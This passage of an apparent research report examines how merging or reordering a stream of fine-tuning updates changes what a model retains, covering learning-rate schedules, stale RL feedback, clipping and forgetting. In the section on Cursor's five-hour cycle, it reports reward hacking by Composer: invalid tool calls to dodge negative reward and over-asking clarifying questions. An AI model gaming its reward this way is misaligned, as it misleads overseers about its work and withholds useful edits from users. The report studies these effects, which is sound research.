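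These figures depend on the curvature. Under linear decay, in a direction ten times steeper, the example with the largest share comes about 82 percent of the way through. In a direction ten times flatter, it is the first example, because the effects of earlier examples hardly fade. A single schedule can therefore give more weight to recent feedback for one behaviour and to early feedback for another.

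For AdamW with weight decay, Bergsma and colleagues obtain the same formula with the weight-decay coefficient in place of $\lambda$ and Adam's steps in place of the minima. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient of 0.1, plausible values for fine-tuning, weight decay would need about a million steps to fade an update. Over a shorter stream, each Adam step's share is then proportional to its learning rate. Earlier feedback can still lose its effect if later gradients undo it or if the best weights for an old example shift as the rest of the model changes. The researchers add a correction for this shift. The correction was large for models trained from scratch but close to zero for a model that continued from a trained checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). An update stream also starts from a trained checkpoint.

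The predictions were tested by training ten models of 610 million parameters on each of several learning-rate schedules. Each of the ten saw the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of its training. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1 percent of its maximum after 70 percent of the steps. The model that saw the code before the drop ended with the lowest loss on code, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly after the drop.

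They found this position by running a finished model over its training batches in their original order and looking for the lowest loss. A laboratory could do the same with a reference run and a condensed run. If the two loss curves over the stream's feedback have different shapes, the runs have retained different updates.

The learning-rate schedule can also cancel almost all of the data's effect. Meta found that ending training on grade-school mathematics problems helped its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model saw this final data in about three steps, while its learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero.

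### What each update brings with it

A developer who runs each update as a separate training job usually restarts the schedule each time. Suppose the 300 steps belong to twelve updates of 25 steps, and in each update $\eta\lambda$ starts at 0.01 and falls linearly almost to zero. The formula gives these shares:

| Schedule over 300 steps | Starting weights | First 25 examples | Last 25 examples |
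|---|---|---|---|
| constant rate | 4.9% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| one linear decay | 22.1% | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| twelve linear decays | 20.9% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

In the stream with twelve decays, the last update counts about four times as much as the first. In a condensed run with one decay over the same examples, the first update counts between five and six times as much as the last. If users' demands shifted during the 90 days, the condensed model would therefore mostly reflect the earlier demands, even though the total amount of change might look right because both runs keep about a fifth of the starting weights.

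To keep the shares, a condensed run has to match the summed learning rate of each original update. If the steps have different learning rates, the merged step should apply each rate to its own batch:

$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j\, g(\theta_0; D_j)$$

In the example, the 25 rates of one update add up to 13 times the peak rate. A laboratory that merged the update into one step and multiplied the peak rate by 25 would give it almost twice its proper influence. (With Adam, the step also needs the correction for batch size.)

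Warm-up and decay reduce the influence of examples at the beginning and end of every update. If the developer shuffles the feedback within each update, this affects all kinds of feedback equally, so matching the sum is enough. If the feedback stays in order of arrival, or if the developer puts refusals last, the same kind of example loses influence in every update, and the condensed run should reproduce that too.

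Many updates also begin by resetting the optimizer's running averages. Adam's first step after a reset uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every weight by the full learning rate $\eta$. In later steps, if the gradients are mostly noise, positive and negative values partly cancel in the running average, and a typical step is only about $0.23\eta$ with the usual averaging constant of 0.9. The first step is thus about four times as long, and it follows the noise of a single batch.

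A stream of 432 updates with resets takes 432 steps immediately after a reset, and a condensed run of 20 updates takes 20. Warm-up shortens these steps, so a condensed run that keeps the resets but omits the warm-up would take full-length steps where the reference run took short ones.

### Experiments on raising the rate again

Most measurements of restarts come from continual pretraining, in which a developer resumes pretraining on a large new dataset. The learning rate is usually very low by the end of pretraining, so the developer has to decide whether to raise it again, or "re-warm" it. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied re-warming in Pythia 410M, a small open model. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to models of up to 10 billion parameters.

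Ibrahim and colleagues first trained a model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English dataset, while the rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003. They then reset the optimizer, raised the rate to 0.0003 again and lowered it over a second dataset, either 300 billion tokens of newer English text or 200 billion tokens of German. Some runs also replayed old data, 5 percent of each batch for English and 25 percent for German. The 405-million-parameter models ended with these losses:

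| Training | Pile, after English | New English | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| re-warmed, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| re-warmed, with replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| both datasets from the start | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the second phase, the loss on the Pile was 2.17. Re-warming the learning rate let the model learn the new data well, but it forgot much of the old data unless training also replayed some of it. Runs that stayed at the low final learning rate forgot the least. Among the re-warmed runs, a higher peak rate led to more learning and more forgetting. The peak rate of each update is therefore one of the settings most likely to affect how much of the original safety training a model keeps, although the experiments measured only loss and benchmark scores.

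Varying the warm-up between 0 and 2 percent of the steps hardly changed the loss after 50 billion tokens. Without a warm-up, the loss briefly spiked, which Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to the high initial rate together with the reset optimizer and noisy gradients from the new data. The spike may matter more in a stream of updates, since an update of a few dozen steps could end before the model recovers.

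Ibrahim and colleagues also found that re-warming can itself cause forgetting. They proposed "infinite" schedules, which hold the rate constant from one dataset to the next and lower it only when the developer needs a finished model. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compared such a schedule with cosine decay restarted for each dataset. Cosine decay lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. In the paper's image experiments, the cosine schedule did better on the current task, but the gap narrowed when the infinite schedule used a suitably low constant rate.

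An infinite schedule would make a stream easier to condense. The developer could train at a constant learning rate throughout and make each release by running a short decay on a copy of the weights. The decays would not accumulate in the main weights, and a condensed run would need only one decay, at the end.

Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) studied a setting closer to an update stream in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*. They applied 20 successive updates, each with its own warm-up and decay, to a model that links images and text. Replacing the cosine decay within each update with a slower kind made almost no difference, but lowering the peak rate from one update to the next helped the model retain much more of its original ability. The model still learned nearly as much when the peaks fell gradually, but far less when they fell more steeply. This suggests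 that, for a condensed run, copying the sequence of peaks matters more than copying the exact shape of each decay.

Decay can also change how a model responds to later training. *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, 2026) compared pretraining with and without decay in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models pretrained at a constant rate performed better after supervised fine-tuning. The paper's analysis found that decay led to sharper minima, where the loss rises more steeply around the final weights. If short fine-tuning decays do the same, each update in a stream would start from a sharper region of the loss than the corresponding part of a condensed run with one decay. Nobody appears to have measured this for such short updates.

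### When the order of the data helps

A curriculum here is any deliberate ordering of training data, such as from easy to hard or from low to high quality. A laboratory that sorts its feedback while condensing it creates a curriculum, perhaps without intending to. Curriculum studies are designed to find the order that gives the best model, but they also show how much the result can change when only the order of the examples changes.

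Many studies of curricula found only small gains. *The Order Is The Message* cites thousands of earlier experiments in which curricula had marginal benefits on clean data when training ran to convergence. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 language models with orderings based on six measures of difficulty. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that such work reported disappointing results because it used cosine schedules, in which the learning rate is lowest at the end of training, when a curriculum presents the best data.

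Luo and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from low to high quality. At a constant learning rate, the sorted data gave a clearly lower loss. This advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed over a longer period or to a lower final value. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. The short decay covers roughly the last fifth of training, and the constant-rate models are averages of the last six checkpoints.

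| Order | Cosine decay | Short decay at the end | Constant rate, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 49.13 | 50.56 | 49.94 |
| low to high quality | 49.73 | 50.34 | 50.95 |

Sorting lowered the score slightly with the short decay and raised it by a point with the constant rate. Under cosine decay, splitting the data into three blocks and sorting within each did better than sorting everything but worse than random order. A laboratory might similarly sort the feedback inside each condensed update.

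*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found the same interaction in more than 250 runs. Its main model had 630 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of general text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. Some runs placed all the mathematics at the very end, while others started it earlier and mixed it with general text. Mixing gave the lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, but putting all the mathematics at the end was best when the rate stayed constant.

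The shares in the one-weight example reverse in the same way. Suppose 30 of the 300 examples are special. With a constant learning rate, their combined share is 26 percent if they come last and 9.5 percent if they are evenly spread. With linear decay to zero, it is 1.5 percent if they come last and 7.8 percent if they are evenly spread.

The best results in the 2026 study came from keeping the learning rate high after mathematics data entered training and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40 percent of the period that included this data. This was true in all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay. The high rate gives the new data a large share, and the late decay then reduces the noise.

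*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared a cosine schedule with one that held the learning rate constant until the last 10 percent of training and then decayed it, each with and without more curated data in that last 10 percent. The constant-then-decay schedule with more curated data scored highest, at 38.10, which at first seems to contradict the findings above. Under the cosine schedule, however, the curated data lowered the score slightly.

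The learning rates probably explain the difference. With the report's peak of 0.001 and final rate of 0.0001, a cosine schedule has fallen to about 12 percent of its peak when the curated data arrives. If the other schedule falls linearly from its peak over the same steps, its average rate is about five times as high. The curated data therefore had far more influence under that schedule.

A result about data order under one learning-rate schedule therefore does not carry over to another. If a laboratory finds that sorting feedback does no harm in a condensed run that ends with a long decay, the decay may have reduced the effect of the last group of examples. The same sorting could matter much more in a stream that restarts its learning rate with every update, especially since the last stage of training often has the most influence on safety behaviour.

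Replay can also make order matter less. Roth and colleagues arranged their 20 updates in several ways, including easy to hard, rare concepts first, similar concepts together and random. The intermediate models differed considerably, but these four orders ended close together, scoring 53.8 to 55.2 on the new tasks and 64.3 to 65.6 on the original abilities. Two-thirds of the training data in each update was replayed from earlier updates or pretraining, so every order ended with a mixture of everything. Removing the replay of earlier updates lowered the score on new tasks by 14 points. The reverse of the rare-first order, with common concepts first and rare ones last, ended noticeably worse, and the model forgot many of the common concepts.

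At the other extreme, *The Order Is The Message* trained a small network on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock). When the data order stayed the same on every pass, the network reached 99.5 percent accuracy on new problems, after 487 passes with one order and 659 with another. Reshuffling the data before each pass gave 0.30 percent accuracy after 5,000 passes. Repeating the same order over hundreds of passes let the small effect of order build up in the same direction. An update stream normally uses each piece of feedback once or a few times, so an effect this large seems unlikely there.

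### Averaging weights instead of lowering the rate

Developers lower the learning rate mainly to reduce gradient noise at the end of training, and the gain can be large. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss when the rate decayed linearly to zero than when it decayed to one-tenth of its peak, even though the second run used 2.5 times as much data. Averaging the weights of several late checkpoints also reduces noise, and it lets the rate stay high.

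Luo and colleagues show how the two are related. Let $M_0$ be a checkpoint and $u_1, \dots, u_4$ the changes between it and the four that follow. The plain average of those four checkpoints is

$$M_0 + u_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_3 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_4$$

Averaging checkpoints reduces the influence of the most recent updates, as decaying the learning rate would. The two differ because the averaged run computed its gradients at weights reached with the high learning rate. A laboratory that saves checkpoints from a condensed run at a constant learning rate could average them in different ways to imitate several schedules without retraining, and see which comes closest to the reference run.

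Averaging checkpoints does not always produce a better model. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaging checkpoints from a long run performed about as well as training with a shorter schedule, but that replacing decay entirely with averaging gave consistently worse results across a set of training benchmarks. Luo and colleagues also found that averaging scored lower than the short decay on randomly ordered data (49.94 against 50.56), but higher on sorted data. The gain was larger when good data was scarce. In runs with 29 billion tokens of ordinary text followed by 5 billion of better text, sorting and averaging together raised the mean score from 47.49 to 48.69. *Puro-2B* (2026) used both for a 2-billion-parameter model.

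A developer can also average across updates by mixing each newly trained model with the previous release. Roth and colleagues tried this with 85 to 95 percent of the weight on the previous release. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the model kept more of its original abilities, particularly over the first updates, but learned somewhat less.

How to condense such mixing depends on how far each update moves the weights. Suppose each update is long enough to bring the weights to the same target, and the developer then keeps 90 percent of the previous release in the mix. After 20 updates, $0.9^{20}$, or 12 percent, of the original distance to the target remains. A single condensed update with one mixing step would leave 90 percent, so the developer would have to lower the old model's proportion to 12 percent. If each update moves the weights only a little, the changes add up, and 90 percent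 is also right for the condensed run.

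## Updating less often: feedback from an outdated model

The calculations so far treated the feedback as fixed, which it is in the log of a finished stream. In a live stream, each update changes the model's answers and therefore the feedback they receive. When releases are less frequent, more of the feedback is on answers from an older version of the model, so the training data changes as well as the arithmetic of the updates.

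### Fewer updates on recorded data

Testing on recorded data isolates the effect of delay. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) tested language models that keep training on a text while they predict it. Every test used the same 100 books in the same order, 11.8 million tokens in all. A fixed model had an average loss of 2.26 per token, and one that kept updating had 2.23. Updating only every *n* steps saved compute but raised the loss. Resetting the weights at the start of each book gave the lowest loss, 2.20, because a model that had specialised in the previous books often did badly at first on the next.

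In *EdgeOL* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on all the data in one stream, varying the number of rounds from 6,000 down to 30. Accuracy fell as the rounds became less frequent. But they averaged accuracy over all the requests that arrived during the stream, so a delay lowers the score even if the final model is just as good. After each change in the kind of images, the first few rounds brought most of the improvement. Their adaptive system merged many of the less useful rounds and froze some layers. It cut fine-tuning time by 64 percent and was slightly more accurate on average than updating on every batch. For a laboratory, this suggests varying *k*, with small updates just after users' demands change and larger ones while they are steady.

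### A rare answer that earns a reward

Suppose a model can give two answers to a certain kind of request. One is sound and earns no reward. The other is flawed but pleases users, so it earns a reward of 1. The model gives the flawed answer with probability $p$, and training adjusts its log-odds $x$:

$$x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dx} = p(1-p)$$

The expected reward is $p$, so the expected policy gradient (the average push RL gives $x$) is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 1\%$ it is 0.0099, because the model rarely gives the flawed answer and training has few chances to reinforce it.

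The table shows the result of a thousand steps of size 0.1 if users always talk to the latest release and training holds the gradient fixed until the next release.

| Releases | Steps between releases | Final share of flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 16% |
| 100 | 10 | 14% |
| 10 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.6% |

Every run takes the same number of steps of the same nominal size. With frequent releases, each step makes the flawed answer a little more common, so more users see and reward it, which makes the next gradient larger. By the time $p$ reaches 16 percent, the gradient is about 14 times its starting value. With a single release, the gradient never reflects this growth.

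If the laboratory trains on the log of the thousand-release run in ten merged steps, the flawed answer ends at about 17 percent, because the log already contains that answer's rising share. The same ten steps on live feedback would give 7.5 percent. A laboratory that validates its condensing method on logs could therefore find almost no error and still forecast a future stream poorly.

Reusing an outdated gradient instead overshoots when the true gradient shrinks along the path. Suppose users punish a bad answer that the model gives 20 percent of the time. As the answer becomes rarer, users have fewer chances to punish it. A thousand steps with the gradient recomputed at each step leave the answer at about 1 percent, whereas a thousand steps reusing the starting gradient push it below one in 10 million. Reusing the starting gradient also drives a rewarded answer too close to certainty if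 the model already gives that answer more than half the time.

In both worked cases, the condensed run makes the deployed model look better than it will be, because it understates how much a rare bad habit grows and overstates how much of a common one is removed.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains Composer in a live stream of this kind. Each five-hour cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, and Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards. It tests each new version, partly on its own benchmark, before releasing it.

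Jackson and colleagues explain that this pace keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. They argue that stale data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps, as happens to the punished answer in the example. Even on-policy feedback is so noisy that they need large batches. Composer's updates are therefore already big, which leaves less room for merging them than one might expect from the number 432. A live condensed run with a *k* of 22 would also keep each version in use for 110 hours, more than four days.

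Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users to measure the benefit. Edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These results are good for the product, but they provide little evidence about the model's values.

Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. In one, the problem came from how Cursor handled the tool calls Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

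The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward favored it no matter how often Composer did it. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

If these habits started out rare, they probably grew as the flawed answer does in the example, and a live condensed run could end before they became common. A condensed run on logs also has to change the reward at the same point in the stream as the staff did, and a merged update that spans the change would mix two rewards. In a forecast, nobody knows when staff will step in. The laboratory could instead use a rule, such as changing the reward once the share of responses with edits drops below some level, but the timing would then depend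 on how fast the habit grows in the condensed run.

### Importance weighting and clipping

A developer who has to train on stale data can try to correct for it. Importance weighting multiplies the contribution of each old answer $y$ by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the probability that the current model gives this answer and $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability under the model that wrote it. If the current model gives the flawed answer 5 percent of the time and the old one gave it 1 percent of the time, each old example counts five times. On average, this restores the gradient $p(1-p)$ exactly.

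The correction becomes noisy as the models move apart. In 100 old conversations, there is a 37 percent chance that the flawed answer does not appear. When it does appear, and its current share is 16 percent, each example has a weight of 16. Answers that the old model never gave cannot receive any weight. The noise is worse for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 percent more likely, the answer's weight is about 21,000. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) describes this exponential drift as an obstacle to training agents on long tasks.

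Most methods therefore limit the weights. Truncated importance sampling caps them, for instance at 2. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL method, uses clipping instead: once a rewarded answer's ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2, the answer stops contributing to the gradient. Here is the expected result in the two-answer example if all thousand steps use data from the original model:

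| Correction | Final share of flawed answers |
|---|---|
| none | 2.6% |
| full importance weights | 16% |
| weights capped at 2 | 5% |
| clipping at 1.2 | 1.2% |

Clipping keeps training stable by holding the model near its last release, so the number of releases limits how far the model can change in total. With ten releases, the flawed answer could rise from 1 percent to at most about $1\% \times 1.2^{10}$, or 6.2 percent. A laboratory that condenses a live stream with a standard RL method may see a habit hardly grow only because clipping limited its growth.

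*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies the same dilemma in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to one prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. With very stale data, the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 blocked useful learning. Widening them to 0 and 5 restored strong early progress, which suggests the old answers were still useful for training, but training could then collapse. The paper traces the collapse to tokens with below-average rewards that the current model had already become unlikely to produce. Making these tokens even less likely resembles overcorrecting the punished answer.

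*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also notes that clipping against a very old model keeps the new one close to an outdated and often worse policy. The AReaL system instead corrects the weights using the model that generated the data and clips against a more recent one.

### How much staleness training tolerates

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect directly in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model in place of human judges. In each round the model wrote enough summaries for *N* updates, so only the first update used fully fresh data. They varied *N* from 1 to 64 over 256 updates, so the run with *N* = 64 collected data only four times.

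With PPO, the summaries got worse as *N* grew, although *N* = 1 and *N* = 2 gave similar results. The researchers also tracked how far the model had moved from its starting point, using an approximation of KL divergence, which measures how much one model's probabilities differ from another's. When they plotted quality against this distance, the runs for all values of *N* fell on roughly the same curve, so stale data slowed the model's progress along the curve without shifting the curve itself. The curve shows only two averages, so it doesn't establish that the same holds for the model's values. If it did, a stale run would resemble an earlier stage of the reference run, and the laboratory could train for longer to make up the difference. In the two-answer example, staleness slows the growth of one habit and speeds up the loss of another, which longer training would not fix.

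Of the training methods they compared, online DPO tolerated staleness best and was the only one to learn reasonably well at *N* = 64. In online DPO, the model writes pairs of answers during training and the reward model ranks them. Larger models tolerated staleness better than small ones. Ordinary offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so it is the extreme case of staleness. The researchers confirmed earlier findings that fixed data give worse results than fresh data.

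Later work extends these measurements to mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for GRPO and two related methods as the number of updates per round rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) reports that staler data make the model's answers lose variety faster. By contrast, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that uses no importance weights and whose accuracy stayed between 46.3 and 46.6 percent whether training refreshed the data every 8 updates or every 128.

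Some runs fail suddenly. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models with 8, 16 or 32 updates between refreshes, at four learning rates. All runs stayed stable when the number of updates between refreshes multiplied by the learning rate was at most 0.0000016, and all collapsed when it was 0.0000032 or above. At a learning rate of 0.0000001, for example, runs with 16 updates between refreshes stayed stable and runs with 32 collapsed.

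When a run collapsed depended only on the learning rate. At 0.0000001, the unstable run collapsed after 320 updates. At ten times that rate, the runs at all three intervals collapsed after 32. Some of these runs improved before they failed, so a laboratory that compared a stale run with the first 100 updates of its reference run could see nothing wrong.

Song and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate proportionally as the interval grows. This helps a developer who only wants stable training, but a lower rate moves the model a shorter distance in the same number of steps. A condensed run then needs more steps to cover the same distance, so it saves rounds of data collection but not training compute.

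The threshold does not apply to other set-ups. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a small mathematics model with a product of interval and learning rate 40 times the level at which Song and colleagues' Llama runs collapsed. With 64 updates between refreshes, uncorrected GRPO still ended its 100 updates at 74 to 78 percent accuracy. With 96 updates between refreshes, accuracy peaked at similar levels and then fell below 30 percent for all three data orders. Truncated importance sampling prevented the drop, and those runs finished at 76 to 79 percent.

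Pan first reached the wrong conclusion about these methods because of two software errors. Clipping appeared to be switched on in the failing runs but never took effect, because the software computed each ratio against the learner's latest probabilities instead of those of the model that generated the data. In a second training system, the queue that delayed the data supplied the same first batch 33 times. Truncated importance sampling collapsed to zero reward there, but reached about 0.70 once each update received a new batch. The recorded age of the data was correct in both cases, so anyone simulating a stream could easily mistake such an error for an effect of staleness.

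*DORA* (2026) offers a rough way to bound the harm from slightly old data. In its runs, accuracy on fresh data improved by 0.113 percent per step, so using data three steps old could lower accuracy by at most about 0.34 percent. Problem difficulty explained a larger gap in the raw success rates, which were 58.9 percent for fresh answers and 55.6 percent for answers one step old. Harder problems take longer to answer, so their answers are more often out of date, and the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. User feedback probably has the same bias. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks, on which users respond only every few hours or less often, so feedback on the longest tasks will tend to be the oldest.

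Like the batch-size studies, these experiments did not measure refusals or honesty, and average accuracy can hold steady while a rare behaviour grows too quickly or too slowly.

### On-policy training and forgetting

Stale data may also change how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either on-policy RL or SFT. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, RL preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities.

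Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, 60 percent in style A and 20 percent in style B. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75 percent A and 25 percent B. This distribution has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original, the smallest possible for a distribution with only correct answers. If a supervised dataset contains only style B, training pushes the model towards a distribution with a divergence of 1.61, for no gain in correctness. They prove that on-policy RL finds the closest correct solution in a simplified setting.

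In a small image task, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across both methods, compared with 71 percent for the language models. This divergence is between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, so a laboratory can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

The researchers also tested whether RL's advantage came from learning from wrong answers. On-policy training on correct answers alone caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, an offline preference method similar to DPO, also uses wrong answers but caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The source of the data therefore seemed to matter more than the use of wrong answers. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model also matched RL itself, which is encouraging for condensed runs on logs because the logged answers come from the reference run's own models.

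A condensed live run falls between these cases, because its data come from an earlier version of the same model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study this kind of training, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It found that SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused considerable forgetting, but that generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. Removing the KL penalty from RL usually made little difference. The tests of forgetting included two safety datasets, which makes the study more relevant to refusals than most. The results suggest that a condensed run needs to refresh its data, but can do so fairly rarely.

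Later studies limit the claim that RL protects old abilities. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on five recent image-and-text tasks in turn. The table compares the model's average accuracy across the tasks when each was tested just after the model learned it with the average when all five were tested at the end of the sequence.

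| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |

RL forgot less than SFT but still forgot a great deal. The researchers argue that a small divergence on the current task protects earlier tasks only when the tasks are similar. Coding feedback could thus change a model's refusals while leaving its coding style almost unchanged. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that standard RL can even make a model worse at problems from its own training set. At the same learning rate, replaying earlier successful answers preserved more performance than a KL penalty did.

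On-policy sampling is also not enough by itself. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examines a method in which the model writes its own answers but learns from a copy of itself that has extra information in its context. The paper proves that learning from this copy generally moves the model further from its starting point than necessary, which predicts more forgetting.

The most direct challenge comes from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026). They trained small models to imitate larger ones and separately varied the source of the training answers, the loss used to compare the two models, and the learning rate. On-policy data gave no consistent protection against forgetting. Average scores on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. With one of the two losses, the lower rate reached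 the same accuracy on the new task with far less forgetting.

This does not remove the feedback loop, because the larger model in these experiments supplies a target for every token, even when the answer is rare. But it matters for merging, which raises the learning rate. Both learning rates ran for 150 steps, so the higher one also gave the model more total training. A condensed run would use the higher rate for fewer steps, which the experiments did not test. A laboratory with logs can separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of old feedback by comparing small steps on stale data with merged steps on the original data. If the merged run causes more forgetting, the learning rate is the more likely cause.

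## Reordering data: why A then B differs from B then A

Sorting a feedback log by topic, as in the grouped run of the example stream, can change the final model even though every example and learning rate stays the same. A short calculation shows how much swapping two neighbouring batches changes the result under plain gradient steps. Differences for longer streams build up from such pairs.

### The order gap for two steps

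The gradient of the loss on batch A at the starting weights $\theta_0$ is $g_A$. The Hessian $H_A$ is the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. With a single weight, $H_A$ is the curvature $\lambda$ from the earlier examples.

A step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. This movement changes the gradient on B by about $-\eta H_B g_A$, so a following step on B gives

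$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta\,(g_B - \eta H_B g_A) + O(\eta^3) = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A + O(\eta^3)$$

where $O(\eta^3)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. The opposite order gives the same expression with $\eta^2 H_A g_B$ as its third term. Subtracting leaves the order gap:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

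The vector in parentheses is the Lie bracket, or commutator, of the two training steps. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves the formula with an explicit bound on the remainder. Halving the learning rate cuts the gap between the two orders to about a quarter of its size.

Both orders share the term $\theta_0 - \eta(g_A+g_B)$, which is where a merged step on A and B would end under the linear scaling rule. The merged step therefore ends $\eta^2 H_B g_A$ away from a reference run that took A first. Merging and reordering both introduce error because the first step changes the gradient at the second. Shuffling does not remove the merging error, since the average endpoint of the two orders is still $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2(H_B g_A + H_A g_B)$ away from the merged one.

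The bracket is zero wherever $H_B g_A = H_A g_B$, for example when the two batches are identical or their losses depend on separate sets of weights. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, notes that if this equality holds at all weights, continuous training on A and then B gives the same result as the reverse, however long each lasts. Dherin also expects a small bracket for two batches from the same task, because their gradients tend to align. But gradients that point the same way can still give a nonzero bracket. With one weight, a curvature of 1 for both batches, and gradients of −1 and −2, the bracket is 1.

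### Blocks and alternation

Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and two losses that pull it in opposite directions:

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta+1)^2$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, a step on A moves the weight to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it to −0.01. The reverse order ends at +0.01. The two results differ by 0.02, as the formula predicts.

Now suppose training takes ten steps on each loss. The table compares starting with A and starting with B when training switches between them after every step, after every two steps, and so on.

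| Steps before switching | Order gap after ten steps on each loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.85 |

The gap grows almost in proportion to the length of the blocks. A long block on A moves the weight most of the way to A's minimum, and the block on B then moves it back past its starting point. The loss on A starts at 0.5, falls to 0.06 after ten steps on A, and rises to 1.01 after ten steps on B. When single steps alternate, starting with A, the loss on A ends at 0.55.

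Numerical analysts meet the same problem when they simulate two processes that act at once, such as a chemical reaction and the spread of heat. In operator splitting, they alternate between the processes, simulating each alone for a short time. The leading error is again a commutator, and shorter turns reduce it. A mirrored sequence, as in Strang splitting, reduces it further. In the example, repeating the pattern A B B A five times instead of alternating single steps reduces the gap from 0.09 to 0.01. A laboratory interleaving two kinds of feedback could use this pattern without extra computation.

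The same arithmetic applies to the stream of twelve updates, with $L_A$ standing for the coding batches and $L_B$ for the refusal batches. Turning the reference order into the grouped order takes 13 swaps of neighbouring batches. Each swap initially shifts the weight by 0.02, and later steps shrink that shift. The reference run ends at a weight of −0.06 and the grouped run at −0.22.

The number of exchanges between neighbouring updates needed to sort a stream grows with the square of the stream's length. A stream of 432 updates that alternated between coding and refusals would need 23,220 exchanges to sort into two blocks. Sorting the whole stream may therefore be harmful even if exchanging any two neighbours is harmless.

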